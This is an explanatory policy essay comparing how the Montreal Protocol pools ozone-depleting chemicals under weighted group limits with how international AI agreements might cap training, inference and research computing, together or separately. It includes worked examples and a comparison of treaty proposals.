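# Pooled or separate limits: how the ozone treaty groups chemicals and how AI agreements could group computing

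## Weighted limits and the kinds of AI computing they could count

Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty agreed in 1987, countries limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A tonne of one such chemical can do far more damage than a tonne of another, so countries multiply the tonnes of each chemical by a number for how damaging it is, then add the results. People who propose international limits on artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They usually want to limit computing, which AI companies use for many purposes, including training models, running them for customers and testing research ideas. An agreement could put all these uses under one limit or give each its own.

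### How a weighted limit works

A weighted total is the sum of each quantity times its weight:

T = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ

Each q is an amount, and each w is a weight that allows amounts of different things to be added together. For ozone, the weight is the chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), which is the ozone loss a tonne of it causes relative to a tonne of the refrigerant CFC-11. Under *Article 3* of the treaty, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), each country multiplies its annual production of every chemical by that chemical's ODP and adds the results within each group of chemicals. The treaty's term for this sum is the "calculated level". The country calculates its imports and exports the same way, and its consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

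Suppose a country may produce a weighted total of up to 100 tonnes a year of two chemicals, A with a weight of 1 and B with a weight of 0.5. It makes 80 tonnes of A and 40 tonnes of B, which comes to 80 + 20 = 100. If it makes 10 fewer tonnes of A, it can make 20 more tonnes of B. The weighted total is still 100, although the country now makes 130 tonnes of chemicals instead of 120. This freedom to substitute one thing for another at the rate the weights set is called fungibility.

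The country can substitute A for B, or B for A, because both are in the same basket, meaning a set of things under one limit. If a third chemical, C, has its own limit, giving up A doesn't entitle the country to make more C. The baskets therefore determine which exchanges are allowed, and the weights set the rate for those exchanges.

### What AI companies use computing for

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts bit by bit. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge body of text or other data. Developers track its progress with loss, a measure of prediction error. Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour, and pretraining loss does not measure these changes. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored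 well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), credits post-training with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest assistants.

Post-training used to take very little computing. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimated that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B on example answers took about 1% as much computing as pretraining it. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers, they put post-training at roughly 20% of training computing, and said they would not have expected such a shift a year earlier. Most developers don't publish the split, so the current share is hard to know. Even a small share can have a large effect. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Training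 Compute Thresholds*, cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be equivalent to a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training computing.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. One request needs far less computing than a training run, but the total for a system with hundreds of millions of users can in time exceed training by several orders of magnitude, according to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. AI companies also run models internally to write code, carry out evaluations and generate the practice attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

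That last use puts inference inside training, sometimes in large amounts. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and learning from it took about 10¹¹, so more than 99% of the computing in its training went into playing the game.

A finished model is also the result of many trials. Research computing covers all the computing a company uses to improve its models: experiments with algorithms and data, the generation of training data, training itself, and the internal inference that supports all three. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls nearly the same category "capabilities R&D". In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the research group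 Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its computing in 2025 for research and development and half for inference. It also estimates that in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs. A rule that counted only final runs would therefore have missed most of the computing OpenAI used to improve its models that year.

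Specialised systems, such as software that picks advertisements, image and video generators, and models of proteins, use the same kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* reports that much of the world's AI computing is still outside the leading laboratories, though OpenAI's share grew in 2025. Computing can be hard to sort by purpose. When Epoch AI's analysts estimated how much computing Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have, they tried to leave out "core business" uses such as advertising, but acknowledged that the distinction isn't clear-cut.

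### Counting operations and counting chips

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Total FLOP measures the size of a computing job, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of computing, much like the distance and speed of a car journey. Heim and Koessler work through an example with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds).

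Companies own or rent many types of chip, so counting chips would be about as uninformative as counting tonnes of chemicals. Analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can theoretically perform each second by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion. (8-bit arithmetic is fast but imprecise, and AI works well despite the imprecision.) Nvidia's newer GB200 equals 2.53 H100s, and Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations, equals about 0.66. A data centre with 1,000 of each of these three chips would hold 1,000 + 2,530 + 656, or about 4,190 H100-equivalents.

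This is a weighted total like the ozone treaty's, with the number of chips as the quantity and their relative speed as the weight. Multiplying it by hours of use gives a measure of consumption instead of capacity. Larsen and Dean propose a unit of that sort for company reports.

ODP measures how much harm a chemical does, whereas the H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip is. An hour on an H100 counts the same whether the chip is training a new model or answering a question about a recipe. Counting FLOP doesn't distinguish between these uses either. Negotiators who wanted weights that reflect danger would need to add a second number for each activity.

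Better algorithms further complicate the count. Effective compute is an attempt to adjust for them. If a new method gets the same result from half the operations, each of its operations counts double. Heim and Koessler think effective compute indicates risk better than raw training compute does, but is much harder to measure.

### Three kinds of limit

Whether one use of computing can replace another depends on what the limit applies to. A per-run threshold limits the computing used in a single training run. An aggregate cap limits the total a company or country uses over a period, such as a year. A capacity limit restricts the chips or processing speed someone holds, regardless of how the chips are used.

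An aggregate cap lets a company shift computing from one use to another. Suppose a company may use 100 units of computing a year and uses 50 to serve customers and 50 for research. If it halves its service to customers, it can move the 25 freed units to research, which then grows by half while the total stays at 100. Under a separate limit of 50 on research, the company could sell those 25 units to customers or leave them idle, but could not use them for research.

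A company can make this exchange only if it controls the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to redirect that computing to research. Including or excluding it changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%, so negotiators of an aggregate cap would have to decide whose total it counts toward.

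An aggregate cap can apply to only some uses of computing. Larsen and Dean would cap research computing at 15% of a company's computing and let the company use the rest for customers, safety research and monitoring for misuse. Because the cap would treat research computing as a single group, a company could still give up a training run to run more experiments.

A per-run threshold leaves much less room for trading between uses of computing. A company that turns customers away can't raise the ceiling on its next training run. It can only trade between stages of the same run, and only if the rule counts them together. The European Union's AI Act does this, although its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP triggers legal duties and doesn't forbid anything. The Act adds together the computing used for pretraining, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, so a developer close to the threshold could shorten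 pretraining to make room for more reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning used little computing at the time and partly because developers repeat it so often. If a binding ceiling followed that advice, post-training would fall outside the limit, and developers could freely move effort there, which would be displacement from a limited basket to an unlimited one.

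A per-run threshold also does not limit the number of runs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At their rated speed, those chips would perform roughly 10²⁹ operations in a year, enough for about a hundred training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP each. Real workloads run well below the rated speed, but even at a third of it the chips could complete more than thirty such runs in a year.

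A capacity limit, by contrast, covers all uses of the chips together by default. If a company may hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, it can train on all of them this month and serve customers on all of them the next. Limiting each use separately would take an additional rule about what the chips may do. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, had reporting thresholds of both types, one for training runs and one for computing clusters. Heim and Koessler point out that the cluster threshold applied to simply possessing hardware, which its owner could use for training or deployment.

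The ozone treaty caps each country's annual total for each group of chemicals. Most published thresholds for AI treaties instead limit the computing used to train a single AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set numerical limits. All four would prohibit training above a ceiling, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, and two would also prohibit processing speeds above a set level. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) also treats a ceiling on training as the standard case, and expects models to keep improving beneath it as data and algorithms get better. The main provision of the draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is a ban on developing AI systems above a set level, although the title suggests a limit on the world's total. Such a ban is closer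 to limiting the size of each batch a factory may make than to limiting a country's yearly output, as the ozone treaty does.

The treaty's rule about exchanging one chemical for another therefore applies little to most of these proposals. It applies much more directly to the plans of late 2026 that would limit a company's total computing. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want to restrict the computing that companies use to improve AI, so they have to decide which uses count. They observe that counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but they prefer a narrower definition so that companies can put their remaining computing into safety work and people outside the companies keep access to the models. Anyone who drafts an aggregate cap also has to decide which kinds of computing should share a limit.

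## What the Montreal Protocol lets producers exchange

The countries that negotiated the ozone treaty in 1987 had to make the same kind of choice about eight chemicals. They put five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents, under one limit, and three halons, used mostly in firefighting equipment, under another. A country could replace one CFC with another, or one halon with another, but could not give up CFCs to make more halons.

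### From tonnes to a calculated level

A country starts with the tonnes of each chemical it produced during the year. Under the definitions in the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), it then subtracts whatever it destroys by an approved method and whatever it uses up as raw material for other chemicals. Recycled chemicals don't count as production. The country's calculated level for each group is the weighted total of what remains.

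Suppose a producer has a limit of 1,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs a year, an ODP-tonne being a tonne multiplied by its ODP. It makes 600 tonnes of CFC-12, with an ODP of 1.0, and 500 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113, with an ODP of 0.8:

600 × 1.0 + 500 × 0.8 = 600 + 400 = 1,000

The producer is at its limit, so to make 100 more tonnes of CFC-113, which count as 80 ODP-tonnes, it must cut CFC-12 by 80 tonnes. It then makes 520 tonnes of CFC-12 and 600 of CFC-113, and the weighted total is still 1,000 ODP-tonnes.

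Halon-1301 has an ODP of 10, so the treaty counts 8 tonnes of it as 80 ODP-tonnes, as much damage as the 80 tonnes of CFC-12 that the producer gave up. But the producer can't make the halon instead, because halons are in a different group with a separate limit.

Countries also have limits on consumption, which is weighted production plus imports minus exports. If the producer above were the only one in its country, and the country imported 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and exported 250 tonnes of CFC-113, its consumption would be 1,000 + 100 − 200 = 900 ODP-tonnes. Since 1993, however, under Article 3 as published by UNEP, a country can't subtract exports to countries outside the treaty. If half of the exports went to such countries, consumption would be 1,000 ODP-tonnes. Any exchange of one chemical for another has to fit under both the production and consumption limits.

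After a scientific assessment, the treaty's members can revise the weights (ODPs) by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote, and the new numbers bind every member. McDonald (1989), in *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances*, a report for the US Department of Energy, notes that the 1987 text left the ODP of halon-2402 "to be determined", and that the members settled on 6.0 in May 1989. They did so before the halon limit began in 1992.

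### Eleven groups, few of them open to exchange

McDonald lists the ODP weights of the original eight chemicals. The weights are 1.0 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. For the halons, they are 3.0 for halon-1211, 6.0 for halon-2402 and 10.0 for halon-1301. All eight chemicals are in Annex A, and later amendments added Annexes B, C, E and F. Annex D lists products that contain the chemicals. The dates below are for developed countries, and developing countries that qualify under Article 5 have later deadlines.

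| Annex and group | Chemicals | First limit | Limit reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Group I | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113, CFC-114, CFC-115 | 1989 | 1996 |
| A, Group II | Halon-1211, halon-1301, halon-2402 | 1992 | 1994 |
| B, Group I | Other fully halogenated CFCs | 1993 | 1996 |
| B, Group II | Carbon tetrachloride | 1995 | 1996 |
| B, Group III | Methyl chloroform | 1993 | 1996 |
| C, Group I | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) | 1996 | 2020 |
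| C, Group II | Hydrobromofluorocarbons | 1996 | 1996 |
| C, Group III | Bromochloromethane | 2002 | 2002 |
| E | Methyl bromide | 1995 | 2005 |
| F, Group I | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) | 2019 | Never |
| F, Group II | HFC-23 | 2019, with the other HFCs | Never |

In practice, producers have been able to exchange one chemical for another only within each of the two CFC groups, the halons, the HCFCs and the HFCs. Carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform, bromochloromethane and methyl bromide each have their own limit, so a producer has nothing to exchange them for. The limit on hydrobromofluorocarbons went straight to zero, which left no production to exchange.

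Some boundaries between groups reflect when chemicals were added to the treaty rather than their chemistry. The CFCs in Annex B are chemically similar to those in Annex A, but negotiators added them in 1990, and countries measure cuts in them from 1989 instead of 1986. A producer could therefore cut CFC-11 to make more CFC-12, but not to make more CFC-13, which is in Annex B. Negotiators who add things to an agreement in stages may end up with more groups than they would have chosen at the outset.

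The treaty's limits mostly ignore what people do with a chemical. A tonne of CFC-12 counts the same in a spray can as in a refrigerator. McDonald explains that users were so numerous and scattered that negotiators chose to limit each country's production, consumption and trade instead. One exception is methyl bromide used to treat goods for quarantine or before shipment, which doesn't count toward a country's limit. Developed countries may also still consume small amounts of HCFCs until 2030, but only for four purposes, including servicing old refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. Even so, inspectors can usually tell which limit applies by identifying the chemical. If an AI agreement set separate limits on training and inference, the same chips could fall under either one, depending on what someone was using them for.

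### How the CFCs came to share a limit

Experts from governments and industry discussed the design of a treaty in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986, three months before negotiations opened. UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986) describes a paper that listed chemical coverage and trading among the main choices in any control strategy. R. C. Knollys, of the Federation of European Aerosol Associations, argued that controlling total emissions would work better in the long run than controlling a single source. Aerosol makers had an obvious interest in that conclusion, because the United States and a few other countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans. Participants then discussed the advantage of an overall limit over separate limits on particular uses.

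The negotiators first disagreed about which chemicals to limit. In December 1986 the European Economic Community (EEC) wanted to begin with CFC-11 and CFC-12 and consider others later, according to UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986). The negotiators' mandate covered only fully halogenated CFCs, whose molecules contain no hydrogen. Delegates split evenly over whether they could discuss other chemicals, and the chairman suggested setting them aside for the time being.

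At the next session, in February 1987, Japan also asked for immediate limits on CFC-11 and CFC-12, with limits on other chemicals to follow after a scientific review. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records two objections. One expert thought it made no sense to control some chemicals while ignoring others with similar effects. Another presented figures to show that controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12 would not protect the ozone layer, even if countries eliminated 95% of them. Canada suggested a scheme in which a chemical would move to a stricter list once its use passed 0.5% of a global emission limit, and to the strictest once it passed 2%.

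In April, the scientists advising the negotiators warned that a treaty would not protect ozone if it let producers replace CFC-11 and CFC-12 with other fully halogenated CFCs, such as CFC-114 and CFC-115, which last a long time in the atmosphere and have high ODPs. In UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on that month's session, they recommended that the treaty consider the long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals "as a group for the purposes of regulation".

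This was a good argument for covering all the CFCs, but it doesn't by itself support pooling them. A separate limit on each CFC would also have stopped producers from switching to an uncontrolled one. The reason to prefer a combined limit is that it costs less, since producers can cut whichever chemical is easiest to give up. The European Commission made a related argument in April, when it defended limits on production over limits on use. It described the right to use CFCs as a scarce resource that markets would allocate most efficiently, and pointed out that the effect of CFCs on the stratosphere didn't depend on where they came from or what people used them for.

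The United States wanted a freeze on all the fully halogenated chemicals, "weighted collectively" by their capacity to deplete ozone. By the end of the April session, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, had announced a decision to consider chemicals in combination, which he called a major advance. The draft that followed limited the combined production of CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, with CFC-114 and CFC-115 in brackets because some delegations wanted more information about them. The EEC still insisted that its own proposals applied only to CFC-11 and CFC-12.

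A combined limit is most useful to a country that needs one chemical much more than the others. Japan is the most likely example. Its trade ministry, METI, lists cleaning semiconductors and precision components among the main uses of CFCs. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, the former chief US negotiator, Benedick (2005), lists Japan among the powerful governments that adamantly opposed controls, and mentions that CFC-113 was used to clean electronic circuit boards. The combined limit allowed Japan to keep more of this solvent by using fewer CFCs in aerosols, whereas a separate limit on CFC-113 would have forced its electronics companies to find another solvent as the limit tightened.

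It is harder to show that this concern shaped the treaty. Japan didn't mention CFC-113 or electronics in its opening statements in February and April. It asked for realistic rules and for attention to economic effects and the availability of alternatives, which could reflect a worry about solvents or many other concerns. Hansard's *Greenhouse effect* records that in December 1988 a British MP asked whether the government had urged Japan to accept limits on CFC-113. The minister replied that Japan had already ratified the treaty, which covered the chemical.

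The freedom to exchange was worth more to some countries than to others, because the same percentage cut could cost them quite different amounts. In the early 1970s, more than half of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 that Americans used went into aerosols, but the United States banned most of those uses in 1978. McDonald points out that other countries could meet the treaty's first cuts by restricting aerosols, whereas the United States had already made that easy reduction.

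### Why the halons got their own limit

The scientists' table from April 1987 lists world production of only about 10,000 tonnes each of halon-1211 and halon-1301, compared with 160,000 tonnes of CFC-113. But when weighted by ozone depletion potential (ODP), the two halons total 130,000 ODP-tonnes (30,000 and 100,000), almost the same as the 128,000 for CFC-113. If halons had shared a limit with the CFCs, as the United States wanted, a country could have made 10 more tonnes of CFC-12 for every tonne of halon-1301 it gave up.

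Experts disagreed about how much halons mattered. At Leesburg, Michael Gibbs, an American consultant, considered their effect relatively small because companies made little of them, kept them inside equipment for years and often recovered them. John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stressed their importance. In February 1987 the negotiators heard that halon-1211 accounted for 8.4% of ozone depletion, but the weights and production figures that the scientists supplied two months later imply about 3%.

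A deeper difficulty was that the correct rate of exchange between halons and CFCs would have depended on how much CFC the world went on to release. Bromine from halons destroys more ozone when the stratosphere contains more chlorine, which comes largely from CFCs. The scientists had calculated the halons' ODPs for the chlorine level of 1987, about 2.5 parts per billion, and warned that the values would rise if chlorine did. They called the values provisional and asked UNEP to arrange better calculations.

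The group's mandate was another obstacle. In April one delegate said the group could consider only fully halogenated CFCs, and Tolba agreed to ask UNEP's governing council for permission to include halons. By July, halons were in UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987). Under the draft, countries would have added all the controlled chemicals together, without groups. A separate paragraph, in brackets, would have frozen production and imports of two halons three years after the treaty took effect, compared with one year for the main freeze. In a footnote, the drafters questioned whether the treaty should cover halons at all and offered an alternative resolution. It cited a need for more data on halons' use, emissions and ODPs, and would have postponed either the freeze or the decision about it until after a scientific review planned for 1990.

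The groups entered the text between that draft and the signing on September 16. Under the final treaty, as McDonald describes it, countries had to freeze CFCs at their 1986 level from July 1989, reduce them to 80% of that level by July 1993 and halve them by July 1998. They had to freeze halons from January 1992, with no cuts to follow. These schedules alone are enough to explain the two groups, because a government that wants one thing to fall faster than another needs a separate total for each. If countries had counted everything together and halved the total, a producer could have kept making halons at the old rate and cut CFCs a little further, or cut halons to keep making more CFCs.

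Separate groups also let governments change one schedule without reopening the other. The treaty at first limited halons less strictly than CFCs. Evidence against both kinds of chemical grew quickly after 1987, and the treaty's members brought the halon limit to zero in 1994, two years before they did the same for CFCs.

### Transfers between countries

Under Article 2(5), a country may transfer part of its production limit to another country. Their combined production in any group of chemicals must stay within their combined limits for that group, and both must notify the treaty's secretariat.

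Suppose two countries may each produce 1,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and 100 of halons. If the first transfers 200 ODP-tonnes of its CFC limit to the second, their CFC limits become 800 and 1,200. The second country can use the extra 200 to produce any Annex A CFCs, but not halons. A transfer moves production between countries without changing the total for each group.

The 1987 treaty allowed these transfers for "industrial rationalization". As limits fell, some factories would become too small to run profitably. McDonald explains that a multinational company could close such a factory and move its production rights to one abroad. The current text no longer restricts most production transfers to that purpose. The rules for consumption are tighter. A developed country may transfer part of its HCFC consumption limit to another developed country only if its own CFC consumption in 1989 was no more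 than 0.25 kilograms per person, weighted by ODP. Members of a regional organisation such as the European Union may also meet their consumption limits jointly.

### Converting allowances in the United States

The treaty sets limits for countries, and each government decides how freely its companies may exchange one chemical for another within those limits. A government can give every chemical its own fixed quota, because the treaty allows members to take stricter measures than it requires.

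The United States passed this freedom on to companies. The EPA gave them allowances for each chemical, and the Clean Air Act, as amended in 1990, let them convert an allowance for one chemical into an allowance for another according to their ODPs. Conversions among the most damaging chemicals had to stay within a group. A company with an allowance for 80 tonnes of CFC-12 could convert it into one for 100 tonnes of CFC-113, before any deduction.

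Congress also required trading to leave total production lower than it would otherwise have been. The EPA's rule in the Federal Register (1992), the US government's official journal, therefore applied an "environmental offset" to domestic trades, deducting a small amount of allowances each time. If the deduction were 1%, the company in the example would have to give up 80.8 tonnes of CFC-12 instead of 80. The offset makes each trade benefit the ozone layer as well as the companies, and leaves some margin if the weights are slightly wrong.

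A later rule, in the Federal Register (1995), gave companies a period to reconcile their accounts through "inter-pollutant transfers". A company that had made slightly too much of one chemical and too little of another could convert allowances to cover the excess. This suggests at least some companies valued the freedom to convert allowances for correcting small errors as well as for planning production.

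It is less clear how much producers exchanged one chemical for another within a group. Gorman and Solomon (2002), in *Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading*, rate participation in CFC transfers between treaty members from 1989 to 1995 as moderate, compared with high for lead trading during the US phase-down of leaded petrol and low for water pollution trading. Their CFC rating doesn't cover exchanges within a group, and figures on those are hard to find. Production statistics alone would not show why a company changed its mix of chemicals. If it made less CFC-12 and more CFC-113, it might have used the pooled limit to keep making a valuable product, or its customers might have wanted more solvent at a time when the limit wasn't binding. The treaty therefore offers a well-tested method for counting several chemicals under one limit, but little evidence of how much money the exchanges saved.

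### Where one group affects another's limit

Two of the treaty's limits depend partly on chemicals outside their own group. HCFCs break down more easily than CFCs and do much less damage to ozone, so producers could use them as temporary replacements. The treaty's members left room for that switch when they capped HCFCs. From 1996, a developed country's HCFC consumption could not exceed its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 2.8% of its 1989 CFC consumption, all measured in ODP-tonnes.

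A country that consumed 10,000 ODP-tonnes of CFCs and 200 of HCFCs in 1989 would have a cap of 280 + 200 = 480 ODP-tonnes, where the 280 is 2.8% of its CFC consumption. The 1987 scientists' table gives HCFC-22, which it calls CFC-22, an ODP of only 0.05, so 280 ODP-tonnes is 5,600 tonnes of HCFC-22. The country could therefore use 56 tonnes of the replacement for every 100 tonnes of CFC-12 it had once used.

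This link is much more restricted than an exchange within a group. It depends only on what a country consumed in 1989, so a country that gave up its remaining CFCs early gained no extra HCFCs, and it could not give up HCFCs to get CFCs back. Negotiators predicted how much substitution would be needed and included a fixed allowance for it in the cap.

They did something similar for HFCs, which replaced many HCFCs and CFCs. HFCs barely affect ozone, and in the 1987 table HFC-134a, under the name CFC-134a, already had an ODP of zero. A limit weighted by ODP would have let countries make as much of it as they liked. But HFCs do warm the climate, and the treaty's members agreed to limit them in the Kigali Amendment of 2016. For these limits, countries weight each HFC by its global warming potential and express the total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The two scales can give very different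 results. CFC-11 and CFC-12 have the same ODP, so a producer could exchange them tonne for tonne, but Japan's Ministry of the Environment lists their global warming potentials as 4,750 and 10,900.

The starting point for a developed country's HFC limit is usually its average annual HFC consumption in 2011–2013 plus 15% of its HCFC baseline. If the HFC average is 10 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and the HCFC baseline is 8 million, the starting point is 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 million. The limit was 90% of the starting point from 2019 to 2023 and is 60%, or 6.72 million tonnes, from 2024 to 2028. It eventually falls to 15%, or 1.68 million. Some developed countries may add 25% of the HCFC baseline instead of 15% and begin their cuts a year later. Because the HCFC baseline includes 2.8% of CFC consumption in 1989, a country's HFC limit in 2036 will still depend slightly on how many CFCs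 it used in 1989.

HFC-23 has its own group within Annex F because factories release it as an unwanted by-product when they make other chemicals, mainly HCFC-22. A limit on production for sale would miss most of the problem. Article 3 therefore requires countries to calculate HFC-23 emissions at each factory that makes HCFCs or HFCs, including leaks and gas from vents but excluding what the factory captures for use, storage or destruction. The separate group is for this emissions rule. The consumption limit covers all of Annex F, so any HFC-23 that a country consumes still counts together with its other HFCs.

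### Exchange before a ban and under a lasting cap

For most of the treaty's chemicals, the freedom to exchange was temporary. Developed countries could substitute one CFC for another under the treaty's limits for six and a half years, from July 1989 to the end of 1995. For halons, they could do so for only two years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfers of allowances for class I controlled substances* (2011), US companies could transfer most allowances only until January 1, 1996, and those for methyl bromide until January 1, 2005, when the treaty's limits on those chemicals reached zero.

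A limit of zero makes the weights irrelevant, except for the exemptions for uses that the treaty's members consider essential. If an ODP was somewhat too low, producers could exploit this for a few years, but each cut reduced the amount they could shift. Every chemical in the group faced the same ban, so exchanges affected only how countries reached zero and how much damage they did on the way.

The HFC limit, by contrast, stays at 15% of the baseline from 2036 onward. Producers will be able to exchange one HFC for another indefinitely, so any error in the weights will matter every year unless the treaty's members correct it. If an AI agreement were meant to cap computing without ever banning it, its negotiators likewise could not count on a later ban to end the effects of a badly chosen weight or basket.

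## The case for one pooled limit

Negotiators who put all AI computing under one limit would not have to divide it into baskets. Few people who write AI proposals argue explicitly for or against a pooled limit, so readers mostly have to infer their positions from what they count toward a limit. The arguments for pooling are that it costs less, needs less inspection, leaves fewer ways around the limit, and avoids a distinction between training and inference that is getting harder to draw.

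### Cutting where it costs least

Companies know much better than governments which of their workloads they could do without, and a pooled limit lets them act on that knowledge. Suppose a company uses 50 units of computing for research and 50 for customers, and a government wants it to use 20 fewer. A unit of research is worth $5 million to the company, and a unit of its least valuable customer work, such as free video generation, is worth $1 million. If separate limits cut each use by 10 units, the company loses $50 million of research and $10 million of customer work, or $60 million in total. If a pooled limit falls from 100 units to 80, the company gives up 20 units of video generation and loses $20 million.

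The same reasoning applied to the CFCs, where producers could cut whichever chemical was easiest to give up. An ODP-tonne of one CFC did about as much harm as an ODP-tonne of another, so their choice made little difference to the ozone layer. But the company in this example saved $40 million by leaving its research untouched, which is a good result if the government wanted to save electricity and a bad one if it wanted to slow the development of more capable models. The cost argument is therefore strongest when a government has no preference about which use shrinks.

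### Counting computing without sorting it

An inspector can measure total computing without knowing what it was for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating it from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak speed and U is the share of that speed they reached. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If 10,000 of them run for 30 days at 40% of that speed, they perform 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total is the same whether the chips trained a model or wrote emails for customers. Under separate limits, inspectors would also have to sort the work by purpose, and would sometimes make mistakes.

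Companies might also prefer a pooled limit, because inspectors would need to see less of what they do. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2025) proposes limits that chips would help to enforce. The chapter *How to not build AGI* suggests that overseers could rely on usage data from the chips, without direct access to models or training data. Overseers could also license a set amount of computing at a time, and the chips would stop when it ran out.

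Pooling makes declared chips easier to check, but it doesn't help inspectors find hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and has cooling equipment that satellites can usually detect. A facility with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and has no distinctive features on the outside.

### Uncounted computing and the blurred line

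Companies can move their work to any use of computing that a limit leaves out. In 1987, the scientists advising the ozone negotiators warned that producers would switch to CFCs outside the treaty. AI developers can switch faster, because changing their methods takes less time than building a chemical factory. Erben and colleagues warn that each new definition of training computing gives developers a reason to design systems that technically comply but defeat the definition's purpose. A limit on all computing removes that reason, at least for anyone whose chips the inspectors can see.

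Definitions are hard to write partly because training now contains so much inference. When a model attempts a mathematics problem during reinforcement learning, it runs the same kind of computation as when a student asks it that question, perhaps on the same chips. For AlphaGo Zero, such attempts made up nearly all the computing in training. Erben and colleagues describe the boundary between training and deployment as "rapidly dissolving", and also point to synthetic data and to models that compute for longer before they answer.

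Computing can also change category after it is done. A company could answer customers' questions in March, keep the answers, and train a new model on the best of them in September. An inspector who classified the March computing as customer service would have been right at the time, but the classification would be wrong by September. Under a pooled limit, the company would count the March computing once, in March, however it later used the answers.

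This argument strongly supports counting training together with the inference that feeds it, but it gives less support for also counting all inference for customers, since an answer that nobody trains on is ordinary inference.

### What eight treaty proposals count

Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 comparison shows how far eight existing proposals go towards pooling. Four of them set numbers: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), Aguirre's essay, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues (2025). The other four, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), Harack and colleagues (2025), Baker and colleagues (2025), and Scher and Thiergart (2025), focus on verification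 and leave the numbers open.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Processing speed banned above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No limit | No threshold |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | No limit | 10²² FLOP; 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; modifications that increase capability |
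| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP; 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
| Wasil and colleagues | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Harack and colleagues | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Baker and colleagues | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| Scher and Thiergart | Not set | Not set | Not set |

None of these numbers caps the total computing a company or country may use in a year. The nearest thing to a worldwide pool is a cap on chip production, which Koopmanschap and Barten find in the proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues. It would restrict every use of AI chips at once, including training models and serving customers, by limiting how many chips are made.

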